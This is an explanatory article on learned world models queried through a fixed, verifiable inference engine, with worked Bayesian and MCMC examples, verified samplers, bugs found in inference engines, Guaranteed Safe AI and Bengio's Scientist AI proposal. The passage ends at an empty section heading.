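# Learned world models queried through a fixed, inspectable inference engine

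## How a world model and an inference engine answer a question

Some proposed AI systems divide the work of answering a question between a world model and an inference engine. The world model describes how some part of the world behaves, precisely enough to assign probabilities to events. The inference engine is a fixed algorithm that people can read, and it computes answers from any world model it receives. The engine does not learn, but machine learning usually supplies some of the world model. For example, a neural network may model how a sensor behaves, or a language model may write the entire description as code. Many engineers use "world model" more narrowly, for neural networks that learn from video to simulate a physical scene. In the broader sense used here, even three numbers can make up a world model, as in the example below.

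Statisticians have long separated models from inference algorithms. *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning* (Staton, 2025), a set of Oxford lecture slides, lists statistical models in one column (Covid-19, the Large Hadron Collider, human cognition) and inference algorithms in another. An epidemiologist can write a model of an outbreak without inventing an inference algorithm for it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guardrail that estimates how likely an AI agent's intended action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Nobody can observe what a blocked action would have done, so trust in the estimate that blocked it has to rest on something other than comparison with outcomes.

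### Queries, evidence and Bayes' rule

A query is a question for the system, usually the probability of one thing given some evidence. The evidence is whatever people or instruments have observed. Before any evidence arrives, the world model assigns each hypothesis a prior probability. The posterior is the set of probabilities that remain after the system has updated the world model on the evidence. Bayes' rule connects the two. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

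P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

The likelihood, P(E given H), measures how strongly the hypothesis predicts the evidence. The denominator, P(E), is the total probability of the evidence across all hypotheses in the model. By the law of total probability, it is found by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and adding the products.

### A worked example

Suppose a sensor tests batches of water for contamination, which has a prior probability of 0.01. A learned sensor model assigns a positive reading a probability of 0.95 if the water is contaminated and 0.05 if it is not. These three numbers make up the whole world model and determine the probability of every combination of water state and sensor reading.

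| Contamination | Reading | Prior × sensor model | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | positive | 0.01 × 0.95 | 0.0095 |
| present | negative | 0.01 × 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| absent | positive | 0.99 × 0.05 | 0.0495 |
| absent | negative | 0.99 × 0.95 | 0.9405 |

The probability of a positive reading is the sum of the two positive rows, 0.0095 + 0.0495 = 0.059. By Bayes' rule, the probability of contamination after a positive reading is 0.0095 / 0.059, or about 0.161. This is lower than many people expect from a sensor that is right 95% of the time, because clean batches far outnumber contaminated ones. Among 10,000 batches, about 100 are contaminated, and 95 of those trigger the sensor. The 9,900 clean batches produce 495 false alarms, so 95 of the 590 positive readings are real.

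An operator can test the figure of 0.059 by counting positive readings. If the model is right, 10,000 readings should include about 590 positives, give or take a few dozen. A count of 800 would show that at least one of the three numbers is wrong. The figure of 0.161 is harder to test, because someone would have to find out which of the positive batches were contaminated, and that isn't possible if the sensor is the only instrument. A question is checkable if people can compare its answer with an observed outcome.

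An answer that cannot be checked now may become checkable later. *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account from LawZero, which is developing Bengio's proposal, gives the example of a system that assigns probability 0.05 to rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Nobody can check that forecast until the date arrives, and even then one day's weather is weak evidence about a probability, so a fair test would need many such forecasts. Likewise, a new laboratory assay for contamination would make the 0.161 checkable.

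Contamination in this example is a latent variable, meaning a quantity in the world model that nobody observes directly. LawZero treats scientific hypotheses the same way. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues formally that, with enough computation, the proposal's trained system converges to the posterior on observable statements. For unobservable statements, the paper claims only that the system will correctly estimate whether the posterior probability lies inside or outside a specified interval. Both claims are about matching the posterior, which may itself be inaccurate.

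### Ways of computing the answer

The table is an example of enumeration. The engine lists every combination of events that the world model allows, computes the probability of each, discards the rows that contradict the evidence and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. This is exact inference, meaning it involves no approximation beyond rounding. It needs two rows here, but each additional yes-or-no unknown doubles the number, so thirty unknowns need about a billion rows.

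Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, avoids listing every possibility by taking a random walk among them. In one simple version, the walk starts at "absent", and at each step the engine proposes a switch to the other state. The switch always happens if the other state is more probable given the evidence. Otherwise it happens with a probability equal to the other state's probability divided by the current state's. For a move from "absent" to "present", that ratio is 0.0095 / 0.0495, or about 0.19, while the move back always happens. The walk therefore spends on average 5.2 steps at "absent" for every step at "present", so its share of time at "present" is 1 / 6.2, or 0.161. Under mild conditions, the long-run frequencies of such a walk provably equal the posterior. The engine used only the ratio of two rows and never computed their total, 0.059, which is why MCMC can work on models whose total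 is infeasible to compute. A finite run can be inaccurate, however, because a large model may have several modes, or regions of high posterior probability, separated by improbable regions. A chain that mixes poorly, meaning that it rarely moves between modes, can spend its entire run in one.

Importance sampling draws guesses from an easy distribution, the proposal, and weights each guess by how well the world model supports it. Suppose the proposal is a fair coin. Each guess of "present" gets the weight 0.0095 / 0.5 = 0.019, and each guess of "absent" gets 0.0495 / 0.5 = 0.099. With 500 guesses of each kind, the weights total 9.5 and 49.5, and the answer is 9.5 / 59, or 0.161 again. How accurate the answer is depends heavily on the proposal. In 1,000 coin-flip guesses, "present" typically comes up between about 484 and 516 times, which gives an answer between 0.153 and 0.170. If the engine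 instead draws its guesses from the prior, only about 10 in 1,000 will be "present". Runs with 7 or 13 are both common, and they give 0.118 and 0.200. Choosing a sensible proposal is easy for two states but hard for large programs, where, according to *Universal Marginaliser for Deep Amortised Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2019), it has tended to require expert knowledge.

Amortised inference trains a neural network to approximate the posterior instead of calculating it for each query. A programmer uses the world model as a simulator to generate many pairs of contamination state and sensor reading, then trains the network to predict the state from the reading. With the usual logarithmic penalty, the output with the lowest average penalty is the posterior, which is 0.161 after a positive reading and about 0.0005 after a negative one. The system in *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic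 Programs* (2016) takes time to build such an approximation in advance so that later queries are fast. Bengio and his co-authors call this sort of network an inference machine, but it is learned, so it is not an inference engine in the sense used above. A network whose training stopped early might return 0.13 instead of 0.161, and a user could not detect the error from that number alone.

### Where learning enters the world model

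ProbComp, the Probabilistic Computation Project, says that engineers write some of its systems' code, some is learned from data, and some is synthesised from natural language. Learning can therefore enter a world model in three places, which differ in how much a person has fixed beforehand.

The most modest approach is to learn only the numbers in a structure that a person wrote. In the water example, a person decides that contamination influences the reading, and the probabilities 0.95 and 0.05 are learned from data. If the sensor returns a photograph instead of a yes or no, a neural network, called a neural factor, can compute the probability of that photograph given contamination. The engine multiplies the network's output by the prior, just as it did with 0.95.

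Learning can also supply the structure, which may include influences nobody thought of, such as humidity setting off the sensor. *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, by Bengio and Hu, points to work that infers a posterior over causal graphs, which are diagrams of what directly influences what. The output is a weighted collection of candidate structures. In the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues, each theory's weight is proportional to its likelihood times a prior that falls exponentially with the length of the theory's description, and an answer averages the predictions of all theories by weight. If two theories are equally short and fit the data equally well, but only one predicts harm, the system should report a substantial probability of harm rather than settle on either theory. In *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026), a neural architecture infers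 programs instead of graphs. Each is a small program that turns one observation into a later one. The architecture selects one primitive operation at a time and executes it before choosing the next. The primitives, the choice among them and their execution are all learned.

Finally, a language model can write the whole model, usually as a probabilistic program. Gordon, Henzinger and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Programming*, define this as an ordinary program that can also draw values at random and condition on observations. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, built such a system and tried it on short stories about sports tournaments. Their language model, Llama-3.1-70B, translates the reported results and the questions into code. It then writes out relevant background in English (for example, that athletes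 differ in strength and stronger ones tend to row faster), sketches which variables depend on which, and turns all this into a program with background, conditions and queries. A general-purpose engine answers the queries. Wong and colleagues used rejection sampling, which runs the program many times and keeps only the runs that agree with the observations. On the water example it would keep about 590 of 10,000 runs and find contamination in about 95 of them.

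In that pipeline, the language model scores its own candidate translations and background descriptions, and the finished program passes if it compiles and returns a result. No step compares the program's probabilities with real tournaments. That is reasonable for modeling how people reason, which was the pipeline's purpose. A system meant to give correct probabilities would need such a comparison, and the inference engine cannot provide one.

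### Why keep the engine separate

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, illustrates much of the appeal with a program that multiplies integers by looking up the answer in an enormous table of unknown origin. The program passes 120 tests. Worden argues that this shows only that it works on those 120 cases, because the table itself is the only theory of the device, and any other entry might be wrong. People trust a pocket calculator because there is a short theory of how it works, from which one can prove that it multiplies any pair of integers correctly. The tests then confirm the theory.

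Worden overstates the case somewhat. If the 120 cases are a random sample, 120 successes are decent evidence that the table errs on fewer than about 3% of similar cases. But that evidence covers only cases that could have been in the sample, which excludes uncheckable questions. A trained network that answers checkable questions well resembles the table, at least to an observer who has no theory of how the network works. An engine that enumerates resembles the calculator, because it performs the same additions and divisions for 0.059, which the operator can check by counting, as for 0.161, which the operator cannot. So if the algorithm does not change between questions, its success on checkable ones might be a reason to trust its answers to uncheckable ones.

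An enumerating engine also keeps related probabilities consistent automatically. Someone could query a neural network directly for the probability of a positive reading, or query it for the probability of contamination and of a positive reading with and without contamination, then calculate the total. The law of total probability requires the two answers to agree, but nothing in ordinary training forces them to. *Latent Coherence* (2026) uses this agreement as a test for language models. Recent results have weakened the contrast between the engine and neural networks. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), language models violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning, but with reasoning they came close to exact posteriors over ten pieces of evidence, at least where a formula for the posterior exists. Where none exists, they needed to write and run code, so they still relied on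 an explicit computation.

On a lecture slide in *Symbolic Reasoning in the Age of Large Language Models*, Van den Broeck (2025) describes logical and probabilistic reasoning algorithms as correct on all problems but limited in scope and intractable. He describes transformers, the networks behind language models, as tractable, unlimited in scope and correct on many problems.

Researchers respond to this tradeoff in four main ways. Some hold that a general engine with a proof of correctness serves every question equally well, so effort should go into better models and faster computation. Bengio and his co-authors consider explicit methods such as MCMC too slow and inaccurate for large world models, and would train a neural network to do the inference. Others would have a trained network make the guesses and a fixed algorithm weight or reject them. Still others argue that the learned components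 determine how reliable the answers are, because even a perfect engine returns only what its world model implies. Bengio and his co-authors also grant that an exact posterior can be wrong if there is too little data or the model misdescribes the world.

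## The case that a fixed engine serves every question equally well

Supporters of fixed engines point out that people can examine the calculation that led to an action being blocked, even when nobody can observe what the action would have done. An inference engine applies the same algorithm to every world model and every query, and mathematicians can prove that the algorithm computes the posterior of whatever model it receives. If the proof is sound and the code follows the algorithm, the calculation is equally accurate whether or not anyone ever learns the true answer.

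### The argument in steps

Different authors have defended different parts of this view. Together the parts make an argument with five premises.

1. Tests by themselves justify trust only in cases that resemble the tested ones. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, state this, and Worden states a stricter version.
2. If a device has a short theory of how it works, engineers can prove theorems about all its inputs and use tests to confirm the theory. Trust then extends beyond the tested cases. Worden states this too.
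3. Inference algorithms such as MCMC have a theory of that kind, because their output provably converges to the posterior for a broad class of world models. *A Lambda-Calculus Foundation for Universal Probabilistic Programming* (2015) contains such a proof for a general probabilistic programming language.
4. The software carries out the algorithm correctly. Tassarotti and Tristan (2023), in *Verified Density Compilation for a Probabilistic Programming Language*, proved this for part of one system. Extending it to whole engines is, for now, an assumption.
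5. The convergence proof holds whether or not anyone can observe the answer to a query. This step is a reconstruction, but it follows from the form of the proof.

The conclusion, also a reconstruction, is that an engine is equally reliable whether or not we can check its answers, so its record on questions we can check is evidence about its answers to the others. This covers only the step from the world model to the answer. If the true false-alarm rate in the water example is 0.08 but the recorded rate is 0.05, a perfect engine will still return 0.161.

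### Why a theory earns more trust than tests

Worden's lookup-table multiplier illustrates the first two premises, because passing 120 tests gives no reason to trust it on any other pair of integers. Under what he calls a Bayesian balance, people should believe a theory only if the data it accounts for contain more information, measured in bits, than the theory does. The rules of long multiplication fit on a page and account for every product anyone has checked. A table of all products of two three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries, and the 120 successful tests confirm only 120 of them.

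In a footnote, Worden considers a tester who starts with some prior probability that the table is correct and raises it after each success. He replies that the prior for such a complex theory is unknown and might be extremely small, so no finite number of successes would bring the probability near 1. The small prior matters less than he suggests. Suppose a tester gives the table one chance in a trillion of being entirely correct, and assumes that otherwise a tenth of its entries are wrong. About 290 random tests without a failure raise the probability that the table is correct above 95%. If the alternative is a table with one wrong entry in 10,000, reaching the same confidence takes about 306,000 tests. Rare errors are therefore a greater obstacle than a small prior. Worden's conclusion still holds for questions whose answers nobody can observe, because a tester cannot sample from them.

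Dalrymple and colleagues give an example in which the test conditions change. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate on similar roads is probably low. But human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, and the million miles would then be weak evidence of the failure rate under the new conditions.

Worden regards a trained neural network as another lookup table. In his view, the only theory of the network is the list of its billions of connection weights, and the only way to predict its output from that list is to run it. He concludes that both the world model and the engine must be conventional software. Most supporters of fixed engines would not go this far, since his requirement would rule out a neural network that scores photographs of the water. The argument in five premises does not need his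 stronger conclusion, because it concerns only the engine. But if a system keeps neural components in its world model, the guarantee covers its arithmetic and, by Worden's reasoning, not the numbers that enter it.

ProbComp (2026), whose tools grew out of open-source platforms at MIT, claims that probabilistic programs, unlike neural networks, "can report what they know, what they don't, and why". In the water example, the posterior of 0.161 expresses both what the evidence supports and how much doubt remains. The table of probabilities shows the reason for the doubt, which is that false alarms outnumber real detections by about five to one. A network trained to output 0.161 would give the number without the table. An operator can also change an assumption in the table and recompute. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the probability after the same positive reading to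 0.49.

The claim holds for uncertainty that the program represents. If humidity sets off the sensor but the program has no variable for humidity, the omission will not show up in the posterior. An engineer who suspects humidity can at least read the program and see that the variable is missing.

### Why the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm works on any model

Premise 3 is easiest to see in the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a widely used form of MCMC. The earlier random walk on two water states was a special case. In general, a state assigns a value to every unknown in the world model. The score f(x) is the prior probability of state x multiplied by the likelihood of the evidence given x. The proposal distribution q(x→y) is the probability that the engine proposes state y when the walk is at x. The algorithm runs as follows.

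1. Start at any state x with a positive score.
2. Draw a candidate state y from the proposal distribution.
3. Use the world model to compute the scores f(x) and f(y).
4. Compute the acceptance ratio r = [f(y) × q(y→x)] / [f(x) × q(x→y)].
5. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is no greater than r, move to y. Otherwise stay at x.
6. Record the current state, even if the walk has not moved, and return to step 2.

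The engine's answer to a yes-or-no query is the share of recorded states in which the answer is yes.

The posterior probability of a state is π(x) = f(x) / P(E), and P(E) cancels in the ratio. Now suppose that the walk's position already follows the posterior. For two different states x and y, the probability that the walk is at x and then moves to y is

π(x) × q(x→y) × min(1, r) = min( π(x) × q(x→y), π(y) × q(y→x) ).

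Swapping x and y leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the walk is as likely to go from x to y as from y to x, a property called detailed balance. Since every pair of states exchanges equal amounts of probability, no state gains or loses any overall, and the position still follows the posterior after the step.

In the water example, suppose the engine proposes "present" 20% of the time when at "absent", and "absent" 80% of the time when at "present". For a move to "present", the ratio is (0.0095 × 0.8) / (0.0495 × 0.2), or about 0.77, so the flow of probability is 0.0495 × 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.0076. For a move to "absent", the ratio exceeds 1 and the engine always accepts, so the flow is 0.0095 × 0.8 = 0.0076. The two flows are equal because the ratio corrects for the lopsided proposals.

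The proof assumes nothing about the world model except that the engine can evaluate f. The scores may come from a table of three numbers, a neural network or a program written by a language model. The proof doesn't involve a query either, so the engine can record its states before anyone asks a question. The same record can then be used to answer every query about that evidence, whether or not the answer can be checked.

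A walk that leaves the posterior unchanged must also converge to it from any starting point, which requires proposals that connect all the states. Tassarotti and Tristan require that the proposal generator be able to produce any state with non-zero posterior probability. *A Lambda-Calculus Foundation for Universal Probabilistic Programming* covers the harder case in which the world model is an arbitrary program. Each state is then a trace, the list of random choices the program made in one run, and the engine proposes a new trace at each step. The paper proves that the walk converges to the distribution the program defines over runs that finish without failing. This result concerns only the limit, and the speed of convergence can vary greatly between models.

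### How accurate a finite number of draws can be

The best uniform guarantee for a finite computation assumes that the engine draws n independent states from the exact posterior. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then limits the chance that the observed share of "yes" differs from the true probability by more than ε. That chance is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²). Setting it to 0.05 and solving for ε gives

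ε = √( ln(40) / 2n ).

With 10,000 draws, the estimated probability for any yes-or-no query is within 0.014 of the true posterior probability at 95% confidence. This bound does not depend on the number of unknowns in the world model or on which query is asked.

Someone who asks k questions needs all k answers to be accurate at once. The chance that at least one answer misses its margin is at most the sum of the individual chances, so limiting each chance to 0.05 / k keeps the total at or below 0.05. This replaces ln(40) in the formula with ln(40k).

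| Questions that one set of 10,000 draws must answer | Margin that covers all of them at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 0.023 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.030 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 0.040 |

With the same number of draws, the error margin for a million questions, most of which can't be checked, is thus only about twice the margin for one. This requires that the questions concern the same evidence and that the list not depend on the draws. Improving accuracy takes more draws than adding questions does, since halving the margin takes four times as many. Bringing a million answers within 0.001 would take about 8.8 million draws.

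The assumption of independent draws from the exact posterior is demanding. Successive states of a Metropolis-Hastings walk depend on each other, so 10,000 of them usually carry less information than 10,000 independent draws. Rejection sampling, which Wong and colleagues used, does produce independent draws from the exact posterior, but in the water example it keeps only 5.9% of its runs, so 10,000 draws take about 170,000 runs. If the evidence had a probability of one in a billion, they would take about ten trillion. The uniform guarantee can also be less useful for some questions than for others. For example, an absolute margin of 0.014 is of little use for events with probabilities much smaller than that.

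### How people can check the engine itself

A theorem about an algorithm does not rule out mistakes in the code. Suppose a programmer generates a random whole number from 0 to 99 by taking a random byte, which ranges from 0 to 255, and keeping the remainder after division by 100. Three byte values lead to each result from 0 to 55, but only two lead to each result from 56 to 99, so each of the smaller results comes up 50% more often. Bagnall, Stewart and Banerjee (2022), in *Formally Verified Samplers from Probabilistic Programs with Loops and Conditioning*, note that this "modulo bias" has led to violations of cryptographic guarantees.

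One remedy is to use a proof assistant, such as Coq (now called Rocq), Isabelle or Lean, which mechanically checks every step of a formal proof. The user has to trust the checker but doesn't have to follow the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a checker can be a few hundred lines of human-written code.

Bagnall and colleagues used Coq to verify Zar, a compiler that turns a probabilistic program into a sampler whose only source of randomness is fair coin flips. To return "yes" with probability 2/3, for example, a sampler can flip two coins, return "no" on two tails, start again on two heads and return "yes" otherwise. Three equally likely outcomes remain, and two of them give "yes". Zar handles programs with unbounded loops and conditioning, and its proof guarantees samples from the program's true posterior as long as the coin flips are fair and independent. This guarantee is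 very close to what premise 4 requires. However, the proof covers only discrete programs with rational probabilities and gives no guarantees about running time, memory or the number of coin flips.

Tassarotti and Tristan's compiler, ProbCompCert, generates code for the score f from models written in a subset of Stan, one of the most widely used probabilistic programming languages. Verification is difficult because a Stan compiler rewrites the model in ways that would look wrong in an ordinary language. For instance, it removes the constraint that a probability lies between 0 and 1, so that the proposal generator can suggest any number, and adjusts the score to compensate. Tassarotti and Tristan proved in Coq that three such transformations preserve the probability distribution that the model defines. Their proof covers part of step 3 above, but not the proposal generator or the loop that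 accepts and rejects proposals. Their proposal generator is also a simple random walk, much less efficient than the one in official Stan. *A Verified Compiler for Probability Density Functions* (2017) had already shown, using Isabelle, that such a proof was feasible for a simpler language.

Rounding is another source of error, because computers usually store real numbers with limited precision. In *Verifying Exact Samplers for Continuous Distributions with a Discrete Program Logic*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in Rocq that samplers for the uniform, Gaussian and Laplace distributions can avoid rounding and produce exactly the right distribution. Their sampler for a uniform number between 0 and 1 stores no digits at first. Whenever a later calculation needs another binary digit, the program flips a coin for it and remembers the result. Their logic does not prove that a program finishes,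 and their proofs assume two standard facts about integrals as axioms.

Researchers have also begun to formalise the mathematics of the algorithms. *A spectral gap for Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm* (2026) studies a version of Metropolis-Hastings whose proposals follow the slope of the posterior. A spectral gap measures how quickly a walk stops depending on its starting point, which detailed balance does not determine. The accompanying Lean development covers all the stated results except four supporting lemmas, and it proves the conclusions that depended on those lemmas by another route. It assumes strong convexity, which rules out posteriors with more than one mode. For *Metropolized backward sampling for conditional sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), an AI model wrote the Lean version from the authors' own proofs. The model departed from those proofs in five steps, and the authors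 documented and kept each change.

If AI models can write such proofs routinely, the labour that has kept verified engines small may become much less of an obstacle. Current proofs cover separate parts of different engines. Zar is proved correct from source program to sampler but does not support continuous variables. ProbCompCert supports them, but its sampling loop is unverified. Becker, Huot and colleagues proved that their compiler, GenJAX, correctly converts models and inference code to run on many values at once (*Probabilistic Programming with Vectorized Programmable Inference*, 2026).

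### Bugs in working engines

Most people who use probabilistic programming rely on engines without such proofs. These engines are harder to test than ordinary software, according to a 2018 talk at POPL, a programming-languages conference. A single run may give an unexpected result from a correct engine or the expected result from an incorrect one, and the tester rarely knows the correct answer in advance.

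According to Tassarotti and Tristan, versions 2.10 to 2.13 of Stan contained a bug that slightly biased the estimates of almost every program, and more than six months passed before anyone noticed. A user who suspected an error would have had trouble telling a bug from a sampler that needed more steps. While verifying their compiler, Tassarotti and Tristan also found a mistake in Stan's reference manual, which treated two ways of writing a model as equivalent when they are equivalent only under certain conditions.

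The most systematic count of inference bugs comes from Dutta, Legunsen and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Probabilistic Programming Systems*. They studied the code histories of Stan, Edward and Pyro and found 118 bug fixes that concerned probabilistic inference. Of these, 35 corrected errors in algorithms or accuracy, which tend to produce plausible but wrong results. Dutta and colleagues then built ProbFuzz, which generates small probabilistic programs, runs them on all three systems and compares the outputs with each other or with an exact answer.

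ProbFuzz found 67 previously unknown bugs, of which developers had accepted 51 when the paper appeared. Five of the 67 were potential accuracy bugs. Most of the others were failures to handle unusual data sizes or boundary values, which usually cause crashes or error codes that a user can see. Many of the bugs were outside the inference algorithms, since 30 of the accepted fixes went into PyTorch, the general numerical library beneath Pyro. In one test, every output was seven times its input, and the program had to infer the factor. Edward, Pyro and the older system BUGS gave posteriors centred on 7, while Stan gave a mean close to 1. Stan printed warnings, but according to its manual, a program can continue to work despite such warnings.

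These counts describe software from 2018 and do not measure how often users received wrong answers. They still bear on premise 4, because some bugs affect only some questions. Several of the accuracy bugs were in the code for a single probability distribution, such as the Cauchy distribution in Pyro. An engine with such a bug could pass every test that avoids the distribution, then fail on a question that uses it and whose answer can't be checked. A bug like the one in Stan 2.10 to 2.13 is less damaging to the argument, because it affected nearly everything and could be found by testing questions with known answers.

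Programmers can use simulated data to test the engine on some questions whose answers cannot be checked against real data. In the water example, a programmer can simulate batches from the world model, record which ones are contaminated, and compare the contaminated share of the positive readings with the engine's answer, which nobody can do with the real batches.

In *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow*, Jarma, Dall and colleagues (2026) automated a related check, which simulates data from known parameter values and tests whether inference recovers them. It was one of 17 checks that they took from a standard textbook, *Statistical Rethinking*, and applied to 59 models written in PyMC, a probabilistic programming language in Python. Because of randomness, 14 of the 17 could in theory pass on one run and fail on the next, but the vast majority of tests gave stable results. The checks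 targeted the models, and they report that automated testing of models is still rare. When a check fails, it can be hard to tell whether the model is wrong or the inference problem is merely difficult, but a proof that the engine is correct would at least rule out engine errors as a cause.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues have developed the safety version of this view. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then guarantees, for example with a proof or a bound on a probability, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The AI system itself can remain a black box. In the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose, the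 verifier estimates the probability of harm, which is an inference query.

The framework ranks world models by how much safety each approach would provide if it succeeded.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so that assumptions about the world remain implicit in the training data and the implementation |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test by checking how much credence it gives to models from the scientific literature |
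| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-generated, after a full audit by human experts |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

Probabilistic programs written by a language model could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. Dalrymple and colleagues allow different levels within one system, such as a rigorous model of the sensors and a weaker one of social behaviour.

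Verifiers have their own scale, from 0 to 10. Probabilistic inference that converges only in the limit, such as Metropolis-Hastings, is at level 6. At level 8 the verifier also has a formula for what it has left uncovered after a finite run, and at level 9 it gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, although their definition of guaranteed safe AI allows guarantees that hold only in the limit. By this standard, the detailed-balance proof and the convergence theorem are not enough for a safety-critical system. Hoeffding's bound on independent draws comes closer, because it bounds the error after a known number of draws.

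A guarantee of any level is relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues show how errors in the model weaken it. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that provably satisfies the specification within the model will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37% if ε is one in 1,000 and 99% if ε is one in 100,000.

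Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model adequately. First, every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. Second, an AI system that could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous would itself be evidence that good models are possible. The first reply is a convincing defence of explicit models over implicit ones, but it does not show that people can write or audit a model good enough for a particular decision. The second is weaker, because the dangerous system's own model might be one that nobody can inspect.

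Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can model human behaviour both accurately and readably, so they suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours without assigning probabilities to them. The specification must then hold for every behaviour in the set. The same approach works in the water example. If an operator knows only that the false-alarm rate lies between 0.02 and 0.08, the engine can repeat its calculation across that range. The probability of contamination after a positive reading then runs from 0.107 to 0.324, and a cautious guardrail would act on the higher figure.

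## The case for learned inference

A proof that an inference engine converges is of little use if it takes too long to converge. Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded, start from this problem. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, keeps the world model separate but answers queries with a trained network called the inference machine. In the 2025 version, a second network generates theories, and the inference machine approximates the weighted average of their predictions.

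### Why they rule out explicit inference

Queries that run from cause to effect can be easy to answer. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a model may directly include the probability that the grass is wet if it is raining. The probability of rain if the grass is wet is harder to compute, because it depends on every other way the grass could have become wet, such as snow, sleet or a sprinkler. Exact inference has to sum over all the variables that are not in the query, such as the sprinkler. This is called marginalisation, and a world model that covered much of science would have far too many variables to sum over.

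MCMC avoids the sum, but Bengio and colleagues write that it "can be very slow and inaccurate", mainly because chains mix poorly. If the states around a mode are all a million times less probable, only about one in a million attempts to leave it will succeed, and a chain that does get out may fall straight back. Good theories are likely to be isolated in this way, because a mixture of two good theories is often a bad one. Each new body of evidence also needs a new chain. Bengio and colleagues cite earlier work on mixing but don't measure it on world models of the size they have in mind. Their case against MCMC is therefore a judgement about scale, and better proposal distributions might weaken it.

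The time amortised inference saves depends on the number of queries. If a chain needs an hour per query and training a network takes 10,000 hours, the network takes less total time after about 10,000 queries. A guardrail that checks every action of a busy AI agent would soon pass that number.

### Go, and training on simulated data

The 2025 paper's main example of a small world model with computationally demanding inference is the board game Go. Its rules fit on one page of code and determine the best move in every position, yet optimal play is computationally infeasible, and even strong play takes large neural networks. Similarly, the equations of physics are short, but calculating a molecule's properties exactly from them is intractable.

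Bengio and colleagues conclude that learning a world model should take much less real data than learning to answer questions directly, because the data only have to identify the rules. They also conclude that a good world model can supply unlimited training data for the inference machine. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, became superhuman by training on games generated from the rules, whereas a program that only imitated expert games could at best match the experts.

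The training works like amortised inference in the water example, except that the programmer first samples a theory to simulate from and varies which variables are the evidence and which are the question. Only one real batch in a hundred is contaminated, but the programmer can simulate a million contaminated ones, so training can cover rare and dangerous situations as thoroughly as common ones.

Go is a favourable case because its rules are known exactly. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind have been less successful when the world model has to be learned. If the learned model is overconfident, training on its simulations can amplify rare errors and produce "false treasures" that exist only in the model. They propose simulating from many plausible theories instead of just the best-fitting one.

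The two networks are also not fully separate. To weight a theory, the system needs the probability of the data under that theory. Computing this usually requires marginalisation, and Bengio and colleagues suggest that the inference machine could estimate it. Theories that are hard to compute with will then tend to get too little weight. Bengio and colleagues see some benefit in this, since it would lead the system to use chemistry for large molecules, where calculating from quantum physics is infeasible. But errors in inference can also end up in the world model, and an auditor who read only the theories would not see where they came from.

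### A loss that is zero only at the posterior

The network cannot be trained to copy the correct posterior, because computing that posterior is the problem it is meant to solve. But the system can compute each hypothesis's score, which is its prior multiplied by its likelihood. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, can learn from these scores. It builds an object, such as a theory, in a sequence of steps, and its training objective makes the probability of producing each object proportional to a positive reward, here the score. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward. In an example from *Generative Flow Networks for ML Researchers*, using this method to search for molecules that bind to a protein would converge on one good molecule and ignore other good candidates.

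One widely used GFlowNet loss is called trajectory balance. For a sequence of steps τ that ends in object x, it is

L(τ) = [ log( Z × F(τ) / ( R(x) × B(τ given x) ) ) ]²

Here R(x) is the reward, F(τ) is the probability that the network takes those steps, and B(τ given x) is the probability that a backward process starting at x retraces them. Z is a single number that the system learns along with the network.

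If the loss is zero for every sequence, then Z × F(τ) = R(x) × B(τ given x). Summing both sides over all sequences that end in x gives Z × q(x) = R(x), because the backward probabilities sum to 1. Here q(x) is the total probability that the network produces x. The values of q(x) also sum to 1, so Z equals the sum of all the rewards. If the reward is the score, Z is P(E) and q(x) is the exact posterior.

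In the water example, the network makes one choice, "present" or "absent", so the backward probability is 1. The rewards are 0.0095 and 0.0495, and both losses are zero only if Z is 0.059 and the probability of "present" is 0.161. If training stops when Z is correct but the network gives "present" a probability of 0.13, the loss is 0.046 for "present" and 0.0013 for "absent". These positive losses show that the network has not reached the posterior, even though nobody has found out whether any real batch was contaminated. The training signal is therefore available even for questions whose answers nobody can check, which is a strong point in favour of the approach.

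In the 2026 version, Bengio and colleagues require this property without choosing a particular loss. Their objective must be zero if the network matches the posterior on every query in a specified family, and positive otherwise.

### What more computation can and cannot do

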